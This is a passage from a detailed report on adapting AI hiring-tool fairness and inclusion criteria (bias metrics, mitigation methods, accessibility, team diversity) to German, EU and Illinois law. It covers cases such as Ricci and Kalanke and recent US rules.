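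The understatement arises partly because the full measure reports the worst difference for any outcome, so a comparison that covers only one outcome will often give a lower figure. An analyst who kept the original income model and compared each of its three outcomes would have found the same 32 points. An analyst can therefore test demographic parity by checking every outcome, without new mathematics. The new measures add more where the kinds of error differ, because a simplified test merges them.

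Taking the worst difference also raises the risk of a false alarm, because the more groups and outcomes the vendor compares, the more likely it is that one will look bad by chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, an unbiased screener would trigger at least one alarm about 64% of the time. Very small groups are a particular problem. If the screener selects two of a group's three applicants, that 67% selection rate becomes the benchmark for every other group's impact ratio. The vendor should set a minimum group size in advance, report any groups below it, and adjust its significance tests for the number of comparisons.

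None of these measures is a legal requirement. Grazioso and colleagues point out that a provider might satisfy, on paper, the AI Act's duty to examine bias with a yes-or-no test. If a claimant later showed a gap in the reserve list, that paperwork would be of little help under equality law.

### "Impact ratio of at least 0.8" in different settings

The comparison behind this criterion is useful almost everywhere, but the pass mark comes from a specific American source. The table gives the outcome for the whole criterion.

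| Setting | Transfer outcome | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring in Illinois | Applies with changed settings | Use 0.8 as one reason to investigate, add a significance test, and give the date and status of the Uniform Guidelines |
| Hiring in New York City | Applies with changed settings | Have an independent auditor calculate the ratios and publish them; the city sets no minimum |
| Hiring in Germany | Useful only as internal evidence | Compare the proportions of each group that succeed and fail; a ratio above 0.8 is no defence |
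| Mortgages and rented housing in the US | Applies with changed settings | Keep the comparison of approval rates but drop any claim that 0.8 is the legal standard |
| Car loans in the US | Useful only as internal evidence, unless a court restores the effects test | Use the ratio to look for signs of intentional discrimination |

For hiring, the vendor could replace the criterion with an instruction to calculate selection rates for all applicants together and for each job type, and to investigate any impact ratio below 0.8 or any z outside −1.96 to 1.96. The overall figures would flag the 1,800 applicants because of z and the 30 because of the ratio, but would also produce some false alarms. The figures for each job type would then help staff explain the gap. The instruction should also require a written explanation of each gap, and the word "pass" should not appear in the results.

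## Correcting a disparity without breaking the law

Many assessment tools follow the group comparison with an instruction such as "mitigate any disparity found". The comparison usually transfers between Germany and Illinois with new settings, because counting interviews does not affect who gets one. Correcting a disparity does, and in both places whether the correction is legal depends on how the vendor makes it.

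The word "any" is also a problem. In the earlier example of 1,800 applicants, the screener selects 30% of the men and 25% of the women, so selecting 40 more women would raise their rate to 30%. But most of that gap came from the mix of jobs people applied for, and there was no gap among applicants for technical jobs. If the vendor selected all 40 from the applicants for other jobs, it would select 28% of the women there and 22.5% of the men, creating a gap that the mix of jobs couldn't explain.

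### Where each correction uses the protected ground

A correction can use applicants' sex when a developer builds the model or when the finished system makes decisions about them. The table shows which applies to each correction.

| Correction | Sex used in building the model? | Sex used in the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a faulty label, such as recruiters' past choices | No | No |
| Oversample women's CVs, or change the labels of women only | Yes | No |
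| Remove or replace a feature | Only to test the effect | No |
| Retrain with a fairness constraint | Yes | Usually not |
| Choose among equally accurate models | Only to compare the finished models | No |
| Set separate cut-offs for women and men | No | Yes |

Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that more data of the same kind does not help if the recorded outcome is a poor measure of the real one. They prefer to change the outcome the model predicts. For example, the vendor could train on blind assessments of CVs instead of recruiters' past invitations, and the hospital that ranked patients by cost could rank them by their number of chronic conditions.

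Oversampling repeats women's CVs in the training data, so the model's errors on them count more. This can improve its accuracy for women without making it worse for men. But if women and men in the original data had different success rates, the extra copies change the overall success rate that the model learns. This distorts the scores, so the vendor has to recalibrate them.

Removing a feature is simple but often reduces the disparity less than hoped, because the model can reconstruct much of its information from other inputs. A screener that no longer uses "uninterrupted employment" may still receive the dates of every job. Replacing the feature with a better measure of what the employer needs, such as total months of relevant experience, is usually more promising.

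With a fairness constraint, the developer changes what the training process tries to minimise:

training loss = prediction error + λ × |men's selection rate − women's selection rate|

If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. As λ rises, training reduces the gap further but allows more prediction errors. The model can then score an applicant without knowing her sex, but it may have closed the gap by rewarding an irrelevant detail that women mention more often than men, such as a netball team. Weerts and colleagues warn that forcing equal selection rates creates "hidden" quotas if the groups differ in how many members are qualified. The vendor therefore needs to check which weights the constraint changed.

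### Choosing among equally accurate models

Two models could each misjudge 300 of the 1,800 applicants, with one making most of its mistakes about qualified women and the other spreading them evenly. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that such pairs exist for almost every prediction problem. A developer who finds a disparity can therefore usually find an equally accurate model with a smaller one. The paper proposes that the law require a reasonable search for one before anyone uses the system.

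Their proposal meets even the strictest version of the less discriminatory alternative test, because they count a model as an alternative only if it performs as well as the original. They make the developer responsible for the search mainly because a rejected applicant cannot retrain a model she has never seen, although Title VII puts the burden of showing an alternative on the complaining party. New York recently wrote this step into state law. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution*, an employee there can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

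The best real example comes from Upstart, which uses machine learning to underwrite loans and agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. It then tried every subset of the model's input features, adjusted the training settings, and accepted any model whose performance fell within the original's margin of uncertainty. Black and colleagues report that the monitor found several viable alternatives. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach would reduce accuracy unacceptably, and after most of two years they reached an impasse.

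Less discriminatory models can exist in a commercial product, but the parties may disagree about what "equally accurate" means. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) concludes that no purely quantitative definition will work and that the law needs a reasonableness standard. The Upstart dispute supports this conclusion, since the monitor had a numerical margin and the company rejected it.

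Sceptics object that a search could go on forever, because the next model might always be a little better. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a stopping rule for developers who retrain a model with different random settings. If one more model costs c, and the developer values each unit of reduced disparity at b, it should stop when:

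expected reduction from one more model ≤ c ÷ b

If a training run costs $50 and the developer values each percentage point of reduced disparity at $5,000, it stops once it expects the next run to reduce the disparity by less than 0.01 of a point. The developer cannot know the expected reduction, so the method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability, which the developer could show to a court. On public credit and housing datasets, the reduction from each extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten.

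That is a good answer to the complaint about endless searching, but the vendor chooses b, so a company that puts little value on reducing disparity can stop almost at once. Random retraining also does not test whether different features would do better, and testing features was a large part of the monitor's search at Upstart.

### The ban on adjusted scores, and *Ricci*

Under Section 703(l) of Title VII (42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l)), employers may not adjust scores, use separate cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results of" an employment-related test on the basis of race, sex or the other grounds that Title VII covers. The section has no exception for small adjustments or good motives, though it does not mention age or disability.

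*Ricci*, the case about New Haven's discarded promotion exam, shows that the problem extends beyond explicit score adjustments. Seventy-seven firefighters completed the lieutenant exam. The city had eight vacancies, and only the top ten scorers, all of them white, were eligible. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer may take a race-based step like discarding the results only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Besides the gap in pass rates, the city needed strong evidence either that the exam was not job related or that the city would have refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

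The city suggested that it could have weighted the oral exam at 70% instead of 40%, which would have brought three Black candidates into consideration. The Court saw no evidence that this weighting was equally valid, and added that changing the weighting could well have violated the ban on altering scores. It also rejected "banding", which treats nearly equal scores as ties, because the city would have adopted it after seeing the results to move minority candidates up the rankings.

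The Court was much more permissive about test design, writing that an employer may consider, before using a test, how to give everyone a fair opportunity. The consultants who wrote the exam had deliberately oversampled minority firefighters when they studied the job, and the Court cited this as a sign of careful work. Oversampling women's CVs before training a model is a similar precaution, though the Court in *Ricci* did not have to decide whether that was lawful.

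Design and results are harder to separate for software, because last month's results help the vendor design next month's model. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo* (2013), a federal appeals court in New York distinguished *Ricci* from a case in which a city had replaced its promotion exam as part of a general overhaul. Under that approach, the vendor can learn from old results and introduce a better model for future vacancies. It risks much more by rerunning a finished ranking because it dislikes the balance of women and men.

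### Is fairness-aware training disparate treatment?

One legal argument against adding a penalty for the gap between women and men to a hiring model rests on Title VII, which makes it unlawful for race or sex to be "a motivating factor for any employment practice". On this argument, the developer adds the penalty because of sex, and the penalty changes who gets an interview. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) describes the anti-classification view, under which any differential treatment based on a protected attribute is discriminatory. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a similar view of neutral changes made to alter the racial balance.

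The law professor Pauline Kim argues that using group membership in training but not in the decision can remove bias from an otherwise unfair process. Under such a model, two applicants with the same CV get the same score, whatever their sex. The 2025 paper also calls it a simplification to equate disparate treatment with any use of a protected variable. Black and colleagues argue that a developer who compares the racial impact of several models is not making a decision about any individual based on race. They concede that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns.

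The New Haven case weakens the point about individual decisions. The city discarded every candidate's result without singling anyone out, and the Supreme Court still found disparate treatment because race was the reason. A better argument for letting employers compare the impacts of alternatives is that Title VII makes them liable for refusing an alternative with less disparate impact. They can't identify one without comparing impacts, so Congress is very unlikely to have meant to forbid the comparison.

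That argument is stronger for a search among equally good models than for a fairness constraint. A constraint that makes the model equally accurate for women and men is easier to defend than one that forces equal selection rates regardless of qualifications, because the latter comes close to the balancing that Title VII expressly does not require. Courts have not settled the question. The answer may also depend on the protected attribute and the employer. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) notes that methods that take a protected attribute as an input can be lawful for one attribute and not another, because different levels of scrutiny apply. This matters most for public employers, whom the Constitution binds directly.

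### The 2026 limits on group preferences in jobs and loans

American employers used to have federal guidance that seemed to support "mitigate any disparity found". The EEOC's 1979 guidelines allowed voluntary measures based on race, sex or national origin if an employer's own analysis revealed an actual or potential adverse impact. The EEOC voted on 29 June 2026 to rescind them, saying they conflicted with the text of Title VII and with later Supreme Court decisions (EEOC, 2026).

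The EEOC's rescission of its affirmative action guidelines took effect on 6 July. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* advises that employers can no longer defend decisions made after that date by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith. But the EEOC cannot overrule *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), in which the Supreme Court upheld a temporary plan that reserved half the places in a training programme for Black employees. *Weber* is unlikely to protect the use of separate cut-off scores for different groups, because Congress added section 703(l) in 1991. Any citation of the guidelines as authority for a tool's group-based corrections should be removed.

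Credit had its own exception, which let lenders run special-purpose credit programs for people who would otherwise struggle to borrow and limit eligibility to a protected group. Under the CFPB's 2026 rule, for-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide eligibility. They may still use other characteristics, such as age or religion, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that they must show that, without the program, each borrower would not get the credit because of that characteristic. Showing that the borrower would get worse terms is no longer enough.

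The same rule makes it riskier for a lender to replace a feature. Regulation B's new commentary treats a neutral criterion as discriminatory if it is a proxy designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected characteristic. A lender that added a neighbourhood variable to raise approvals for Black applicants could meet that definition. But Greenberg Traurig notes that the CFPB still permits programs aimed at particular areas or income levels if they do not use protected characteristics directly. The outcome may depend on the lender's recorded reason for choosing the variable.

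### Mitigation and positive action in the EU

From December 2027, the AI Act will require providers to mitigate bias in data but let them choose the method. This duty does not override equality law, so the vendor could not defend a separate cut-off by calling it mitigation.

A lower cut-off for women treats men less favourably because of their sex, which is direct discrimination. Grazioso and colleagues point out that EU law allows only express exceptions to the ban on direct discrimination. The relevant exception is positive action, which covers measures to prevent or compensate for a group's disadvantages. EU law lets member states permit positive action but does not generally require it. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act also lets private employers take such measures if they are suitable and appropriate.

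The Court of Justice has set strict limits on preferences in hiring. In *Kalanke* (C-450/93, 1995), it rejected a Bremen rule because the rule automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men at pay grades where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (C-409/95, 1997), it accepted a similar rule that let the employer choose the man if reasons specific to him tilted the balance. In *Abrahamsson* (C-407/98, 2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that let a university appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

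An interview does not guarantee a job, and the Court has allowed stronger preferences at the interview stage than in hiring. In *Badeck* (C-158/97, 2000), it accepted a law of the German state of Hesse that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in parts of the public service where women were under-represented. An employer in Munich could cite that decision if it invited every woman who met the published requirements. An automatic four-point discount on the score would be harder to defend.

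Weerts and colleagues suggest that a scoring system might satisfy these cases by treating scores within 0.05 of each other, such as a woman's 0.90 and a man's 0.92, as a tie. The employer could then prefer the under-represented group, provided a person can review the case and decide otherwise. This version of a group preference has the best chance of being lawful in Germany. But it bands scores in order to prefer one group, and the *Ricci* judgment suggests that an employer in Illinois would break section 703(l) by doing that.

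Weerts and colleagues also argue that many corrections are not positive action, because they stop a system from discriminating. The Dutch dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm so that dark-skinned and non-Dutch users appeared as often as others. The Institute answered that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act. The reasoning is persuasive for a faulty label or a model that is less accurate for one group. But it may not carry over from dating apps to hiring, where helping one candidate can take a job from another, and the Institute does not bind German courts. Weerts and colleagues accept that without evidence of how the bias arose, a correction can go too far and become positive action.

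### Forty more women, by two routes

Suppose the vendor split the 1,800 applicants by job type and qualification and found the more serious of the two situations described earlier. For technical jobs, the screener selects 82.5% of qualified men but only 55% of qualified women. The cause is the weight it gives to uninterrupted employment, which is a poor predictor of technical skill.

The quick solution is a separate cut-off for women. If men need a score of 70, the vendor might lower the women's cut-off to 66 and get its 40 extra women. A man with 68 would then be rejected while a woman with the same score got an interview. If the employer has only 500 interview places, 40 men lose theirs, and the men's rate falls to 26%, below the women's. The separate cut-off also leaves the faulty ranking in place. It admits women who scored just below 70, who may not be the qualified women the screener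 missed.

The alternative is to replace uninterrupted employment with total months of relevant experience for everyone. If the new model found qualified women for technical jobs as reliably as it found qualified men, and nothing else changed, it would select 33 more women, raising women's overall selection rate to 29%. The vendor should stop there, because the only reason to select another seven women would be to make the totals match.

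| | Separate cut-off for women | Changed feature set for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Unlawful under section 703(l) or the general ban on disparate treatment | Probably lawful for future vacancies, if the employer can show that the new feature suits the job |
| Germany | Direct discrimination against men, unless it meets the narrow conditions for positive action | Lawful on ordinary principles, and evidence that the old feature was not necessary |

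Correcting the rejections of women the screener has already turned down is harder in Illinois. Inviting them now could change a finished result because of sex, so the employer would want the strong evidence that *Ricci* requires. It may have that evidence here, since the old feature was not job related and a better one was available. Even then, it should rescore all 1,800 applicants and also invite the men who benefit.

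### A mitigation criterion for both places

The vendor could replace "mitigate any disparity found" with this wording:

If a gap reaches the level set in advance, the organisation should find its cause before changing the system. It should correct any label, feature or shortage of data that makes the system worse at judging suitability for the job, and apply the correction to everyone. It should also compare practical alternatives that perform about as well, and either adopt one with a smaller gap or record why it did not. It should test the change on data not used to build it. The organisation should not change a person's score, cut-off or rank because of a protected characteristic, or train the system to reach a fixed selection rate for any group. It should take legal advice before using a protected characteristic in training or changing results that applicants already have.

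Applying the old wording in Illinois is unlawful if staff take it as permission to adjust scores. The new wording can be used there with changes, mainly to the list of protected grounds and the evidence of job relatedness. A German version could add that the employer may consider positive action after separate legal advice. A version for American lenders should require a written business reason for each new variable, dated before anyone sees how the variable affects approval rates by group.

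## Carrying over criteria on accessibility, participation and team diversity

Many inclusion items in an assessment tool cover whether a blind applicant can complete the form, whether the developers consulted the people their system affects, and who works on the development team. Comparing selection rates between groups can't replace these items, because an applicant who gives up on an inaccessible form never appears in the figures. The legal basis of the items varies widely: one may reflect a legal duty in both Germany and Illinois, while another is an instruction that an Illinois employer could not lawfully follow.

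### The Inclusive AI Question Bank

*A Question Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity* (Shams, Zowghi and Bano, 2025) offers 253 questions for judging how inclusive an AI system is, grouped under five pillars: humans, data, process, system and governance. The three researchers work at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency.

The researchers started with the 46 guidelines for AI teams in *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence* (Zowghi and da Rimini, 2023). They wrote 128 questions by hand and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write another 230 from the same guidelines. After merging the two sets and removing duplicates and questions of opinion, they had 223. GPT-4o then wrote 395 more from a list of known challenges, and the researchers kept 15 of those questions. The last 15 came from an older question bank on responsible AI, which drew on frameworks from the United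 States, the EU, Canada, Australia and Microsoft.

Using the bank in Germany therefore means transferring it to a different legal setting, just as using it in Illinois does. Zowghi and da Rimini took their list of human attributes from an international human rights covenant and Australian discrimination law, so the vendor has to replace the list in both places. For example, it includes political opinion and criminal record, which Title VII does not cover.

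Shams and colleagues checked the questions with a simulated user study. They used GPT-4o to generate a list of 25 AI-related jobs and kept 14 after finding that some of the others did not exist. They then used it to generate five personas for each job, with varied backgrounds, seniority and employers. For each of the 70 personas, they generated answers to five questions, including which items were relevant to the persona's work and which the persona would change.

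The researchers reworded seven questions as a result of the study, and their summary of the answers about usefulness contains no criticism. They report that questions from the humans pillar were the most relevant for ten of the 14 jobs, but their table supports only nine, including one tie. For eight jobs, the personas chose no questions from the system pillar. These jobs included machine learning engineer, even though the pillar covers whether developers adjust bias mitigation during model training. The researchers see this as a gap in how these roles approach inclusion, but it is more likely a quirk of the simulation. GPT-4o helped write the questions and then simulated all the personas who judged them, so the study may have caught unclear wording but is weak evidence that the question bank works.

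Shams and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested the bank in a real AI project. They also warn that a question that matters in hiring may matter little in entertainment, and that differences between the EU AI Act and US frameworks may affect which criteria apply. As a precaution, they spread the personas across sectors such as health and finance, but this does not address differences in law.

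### A survey of practitioners

Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025), in *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, surveyed 61 people who work on AI, between October and December 2024. The answers suggest that practitioners value inclusion more than their organisations practise it:

| Topic | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Diverse data reduces bias | 87% |
| Their organisation audits datasets for bias | 41% |
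| Diverse teams reduce bias | 67% |
| Their organisation considers inclusion before and during development | 59% |
| It still does so after development | 41% |
| It has fully implemented policies on diversity and inclusion in AI | 18% |

Respondents most often made datasets inclusive by anonymising them, which 62% reported. This protects privacy but can remove the information needed to find a disparity. Nearly half named the lack of accurate demographic data as a challenge.

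The survey is too small and unrepresentative to describe the industry. The respondents were volunteers, 67% were men and 70% identified as Asian, and the results do not include the countries they worked in. Some findings concern very few people. For example, the paper describes the 10% who saw little or no benefit in diverse teams as mostly men, but that group is six of the 61 respondents.

Malik and colleagues also describe a retreat from diversity programs in the US and UK, which they believe supports their concerns. Their survey closed before the US orders of January 2025, so it cannot show those orders' effects.

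### Accessibility for disabled people

One question in the humans pillar is whether AI systems "accommodate a wide range of individual preferences and abilities, considering marginalized groups". It sets no standard, so almost any vendor could answer yes. Shams and colleagues give the example of a customer service tool that works with a blind user's screen reader and provides text for deaf users. The disability access part of the question has a firmer legal basis than almost anything else in the question bank.

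Article 16(l) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 16*, obliges providers of high-risk systems to meet accessibility requirements under two directives. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/2102* (2016) covers the websites and mobile apps of public bodies. Directive (EU) 2019/882, the European Accessibility Act, sets minimum requirements for key products and services, as the Council of the EU explains. Under Recital 80, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers should also build accessibility into the design. Like the Act's other duties for recruitment systems, Article 16(l) applies from 2 December 2027.

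It is unclear whether Article 16(l) requires a CV screener sold to a private employer to be accessible. The European Accessibility Act covers a list of consumer products and services, such as smartphones, banking and online shopping, but not recruitment software. On a narrow reading, Article 16(l) applies only where the accessibility directives already do, so the screener must be accessible when the city of Munich uses it on its website but not when a manufacturer does. On a broad reading, every high-risk system must meet the directives' technical requirements. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act* treats the article as more than a cross-reference. The broad reading is more convincing, because the narrow one would add little to existing duties.

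Directive 2000/78/EC already places a separate duty on the employer to provide reasonable accommodation for disabled applicants and employees, unless the burden would be disproportionate. If a blind applicant cannot use the form, the employer may have to accept her CV by email and make sure someone considers it.

In *Ensure accessibility requirements for all AI* (2022), the European Disability Forum criticised the original AI Act proposal for leaving accessibility to voluntary codes. In *Ensure horizontal and mainstreamed accessibility requirements for all Artificial Intelligence (AI) systems*, it argues for an accessibility duty that covers every system, whatever its risk class. One of the Forum's examples is a self-driving car whose controls a disabled passenger cannot operate. The argument is persuasive because a product's risk class has little to do with whether a disabled person can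 use it.

In the US, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires employers with at least 15 employees to provide reasonable accommodation. It also prohibits selection criteria that screen out disabled people, unless the criteria are job related and consistent with business necessity. A test must measure the skill it claims to measure rather than the applicant's impairment, except where the job requires the impaired ability. For example, if a video interview tool gives low "communication" scores to people who stutter, an applicant for an accounting job who stutters could challenge her score under the ADA without statistics about other applicants.

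Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act forbids disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and section 508 requires federal agencies to buy and use accessible technology. A 2024 Justice Department rule under the ADA sets a technical standard for the websites and apps of state and local governments. Vendors with public-sector customers should check the rule's current compliance dates.

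Accessibility tests are easier to transfer than fairness metrics because the EU and the US both draw on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). The 2021 version of the European standard for accessible technology and the Justice Department's rule both use WCAG 2.1 for websites, while the section 508 standards use the older WCAG 2.0. A web page that meets version 2.1 also meets version 2.0 at the same conformance level. The vendor can therefore reuse most of its European test of the application form, provided it also tests the recruiters' dashboard, since some recruiters are disabled.

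A ranking can be unfair even when the application form is accessible. A blind applicant may complete the form easily and still lose points for a year she spent in medical treatment. The tool therefore needs a separate item on whether any feature lowers applicants' scores because of the effects of a disability.

### Language and access to technology

The bank also has items on multilingual options, network access and AI training for particular communities. Neither Germany nor Illinois has a general rule that private employers must accept applications in several languages. But if a screener requires fluent German for warehouse work that does not need it, the requirement may indirectly discriminate by ethnic origin. In Illinois, the corresponding claim would be based on national origin. An item on language can therefore help the vendor find an unnecessary barrier, even though no law requires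 the item.

US health care has more specific rules. The health department's 2024 regulations require hospitals with federal funding to take reasonable steps to serve patients with limited English. If a hospital uses machine translation for critical text, such as a consent form, a qualified human translator must review the translation. Executive Order 14224 of March 2025 made English the official language of the United States and revoked an earlier order on language services. It did not repeal these regulations, though hospitals should check the current text.

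The items on AI literacy need to be split. The AI Act's literacy duty concerns an organisation's own staff, while the bank also includes a question on whether organisations work with civil society groups to expand AI education. That work may be worthwhile, but the answer gives no information about the screener, so the vendor can leave the question out of a product assessment.

### Participation of affected people

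Several questions in the bank concern who can influence the system. One is whether end-users, AI practitioners and subject experts take part throughout its life. Others are whether people can report harm and whether the developers act on the reports. Another is whether a project relies on marginalised team members to represent their whole community, which Zowghi and da Rimini warn against because people within a community have different views.

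Most of these criteria are voluntary under the AI Act. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which can cover stakeholder participation and diverse development teams, but a provider that ignores both does not breach the Act.

National law can require participation. In Germany, an employer with a works council, which employees elect to represent them, needs the council's agreement to its guidelines for selecting staff. A 2021 amendment confirmed that this also applies if the employer uses AI to draw up the guidelines. If the Munich manufacturer has a works council, it may therefore need the council's agreement to the screener's criteria. The council represents employees, but not the outside applicants the screener rejects.

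Federal law has no equivalent for applicants in Illinois. The vendor may still invite people to try the system, which may reveal a problem before anyone complains. It should choose paid testers carefully, because section 1981, a federal civil rights law, forbids race discrimination in contracts. Advertising openly and asking for relevant experience, such as using a screen reader or returning to work after caring for a child, is safer than reserving places by race.

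An item on complaints channels will have a firmer legal basis in Colorado from January 2027, when the state's duties on data correction and human review take effect.

### Diversity of the development team

Zowghi and da Rimini recommend that data science teams be as diverse as the populations their systems affect, and that organisations monitor "diversity and inclusion employment targets". The question bank draws on this advice in a question about whether diverse groups are represented in AI teams. Asking this question is lawful in Illinois, but hiring a woman over a better-qualified man to improve the answer violates Title VII.

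Recent changes have made such decisions riskier. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that members of majority groups do not face a higher evidentiary standard when they bring Title VII claims. The EEOC has also rescinded the guidelines that protected voluntary affirmative action.

In January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Orders 14151 and 14173 against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. Order 14173 requires federal contractors and grant recipients to certify that they do not operate DEI programs that violate federal anti-discrimination law. A false certification can lead to liability under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages.

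On 6 February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and Virginia among other states, vacated an injunction against parts of both orders, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Potomac Law's *Fourth Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction on Anti-DEI Executive Orders* stresses that the ruling was narrow, because the court considered only whether the orders are unconstitutional on their face and did not decide whether any particular program is legal. JD Supra's *Fourth Circuit’s Narrow Ruling on Anti-DEI Executive Orders* adds that employers still have no definition of "unlawful DEI" and that the decision does not settle the matter. Anyone about to sign a certification should check for later orders and rulings.

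The orders do not make every team-diversity item unlawful, because the certification concerns programs that break existing law. The safest kind of item is about what the team knows. For example, a developer who has worked in German recruitment would probably notice if the model misread apprenticeships. Zowghi and da Rimini cite a World Economic Forum recommendation to hire people with backgrounds in fields such as social work, education and journalism. An employer can follow that advice without considering anyone's race or sex. The employer should record why the expertise helps the product, in case someone alleges that the real aim was racial balance.

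In Germany, a vendor can set a target for women on its team within the limits on positive action. Measuring ethnic diversity is harder, because Article 4a of the AI Act does not cover recording developers' ethnic origins for a purpose other than finding bias in an AI system. The vendor would need another exception under data protection law or a truly anonymous survey, which is hard to run in a team of eight.

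German employers with at least 20 jobs must fill 5% of them with severely disabled people or pay a levy. In the US, people cannot bring a claim under the ADA that an employer disadvantaged them because they are not disabled. A tool should therefore assess disability targets separately from racial ones, since a target for disabled staff can be lawful, or even mandatory, where a target by race is not.

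### Model outputs and federal contracts

Another question is whether developers "incorporate diverse values and cultural perspectives from multiple stakeholders and populations" in their models. This has little relevance to a program that only ranks CVs, but more to a large language model (LLM) that also drafts job advertisements and answers applicants' questions. Applying the criterion to such an LLM may conflict with US procurement policy.

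Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (23 July 2025), allows federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the order counts "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideological biases that the government wants to keep out of the models it buys.

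*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House's budget office (OMB), explains how agencies should apply the order. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies must include terms on both principles in new contracts and should add them to existing ones where practicable. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

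Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that the memorandum reads more like rules for high-risk contracts than the order does. Much of the memorandum concerns documentation. Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask how the vendor evaluated bias and what it found. An item that requires bias testing therefore carries over, though OMB's example test uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A vendor could add pairs of CVs that are identical except for a male or female name, because a summary that changes with the name is inaccurate as well as unfair.

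Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation makes it easier for vendors to reuse European test results, but it also means that the good results an agency receives may reflect an easy test.

One optional disclosure lets an agency ask about any changes that a vendor made to comply with regulation from "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". This wording covers bias mitigation under the AI Act and, read literally, changes made to comply with Illinois or Colorado law. Disclosing a change does not make it a violation, but the vendor should record the technical reason for each one, since "retrained because the model misread foreign qualifications" will be easier to defend than "adjusted outputs to promote diversity".

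These rules cover LLMs that federal agencies buy, including those inside other products, and agencies must consider whether to extend the rules to other kinds of AI. They do not apply to a private employer in Chicago, and national security systems are exempt. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the memorandum as in force since 11 March 2026. The memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

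### Governance and the NIST framework

The bank's governance questions include whether bias mitigation follows "relevant existing and emerging State and Federal legislation". In Germany, this question should refer to EU and national law. It also needs a date and a list of statutes, because an employer that last checked in 2024 could answer yes while relying on a Colorado law that no longer exists. Following "emerging" legislation is risky for the same reason.

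Many governance items come from the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In section Govern 3, NIST advises organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they manage AI risks. That wording was still online in July 2026.

The diversity language in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework will probably not last. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to DEI, misinformation and climate change. By August 2026, NIST had posted a notice that a revision was in progress, and it intends to update the accompanying Playbook afterwards. NIST's digital identity guidelines are a precedent. Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025) reports that "equity" appeared about 30 times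 in the first two drafts but not in the final version.

The revision will not change anyone's duties under the ADA, even if it removes "accessibility" along with the words around it. The framework also lists fairness, "with harmful biases managed", as a feature of trustworthy AI, and the Action Plan's instruction does not mention bias. A tool should cite the version of the framework it uses. This matters in Texas, where one defence under the state's AI law depends on following the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

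### Keeping items that no law requires

The best argument for keeping voluntary items is that they can reveal problems the statistics miss. An Illinois employer, for example, usually cannot compare selection rates for disabled applicants because the ADA limits questions about disability before a job offer. Asking disabled people to try the form may be the only way to discover a barrier before someone complains. A voluntary item can also produce useful evidence if a court later asks what the employer knew and did.

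Keeping these criteria has drawbacks, starting with the time it takes to answer 253 questions. Staff who have to justify dozens of answers about community education may spend less time on the application form. Some items also create legal risk. For example, a written hiring target by race could become evidence in a Title VII case or contradict a contractor's certification.

The evidence for team-diversity items is weaker than their supporters suggest. Two-thirds of the practitioners surveyed by Malik and colleagues believe that diverse teams reduce bias, but the survey did not compare systems built by different teams. People with different experience plausibly notice different faults. That supports asking who reviewed the system and what they found, more than it supports counting team members by demographic group.

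Shams and colleagues plan to add a dashboard and a score for an organisation's progress on diversity and inclusion. A single score would be a mistake for a tool used in both the EU and the US, because a company could offset an inaccessible form with training sessions, or earn points in Illinois for an illegal hiring preference. The vendor should report legal duties separately and keep a voluntary item only if it is lawful and the answer could lead someone to change the system.

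| Type of item | Germany | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility for disabled people | Applies with changed settings; reasonable accommodation now, Article 16(l) from December 2027 | Applies with changed settings, under the ADA |
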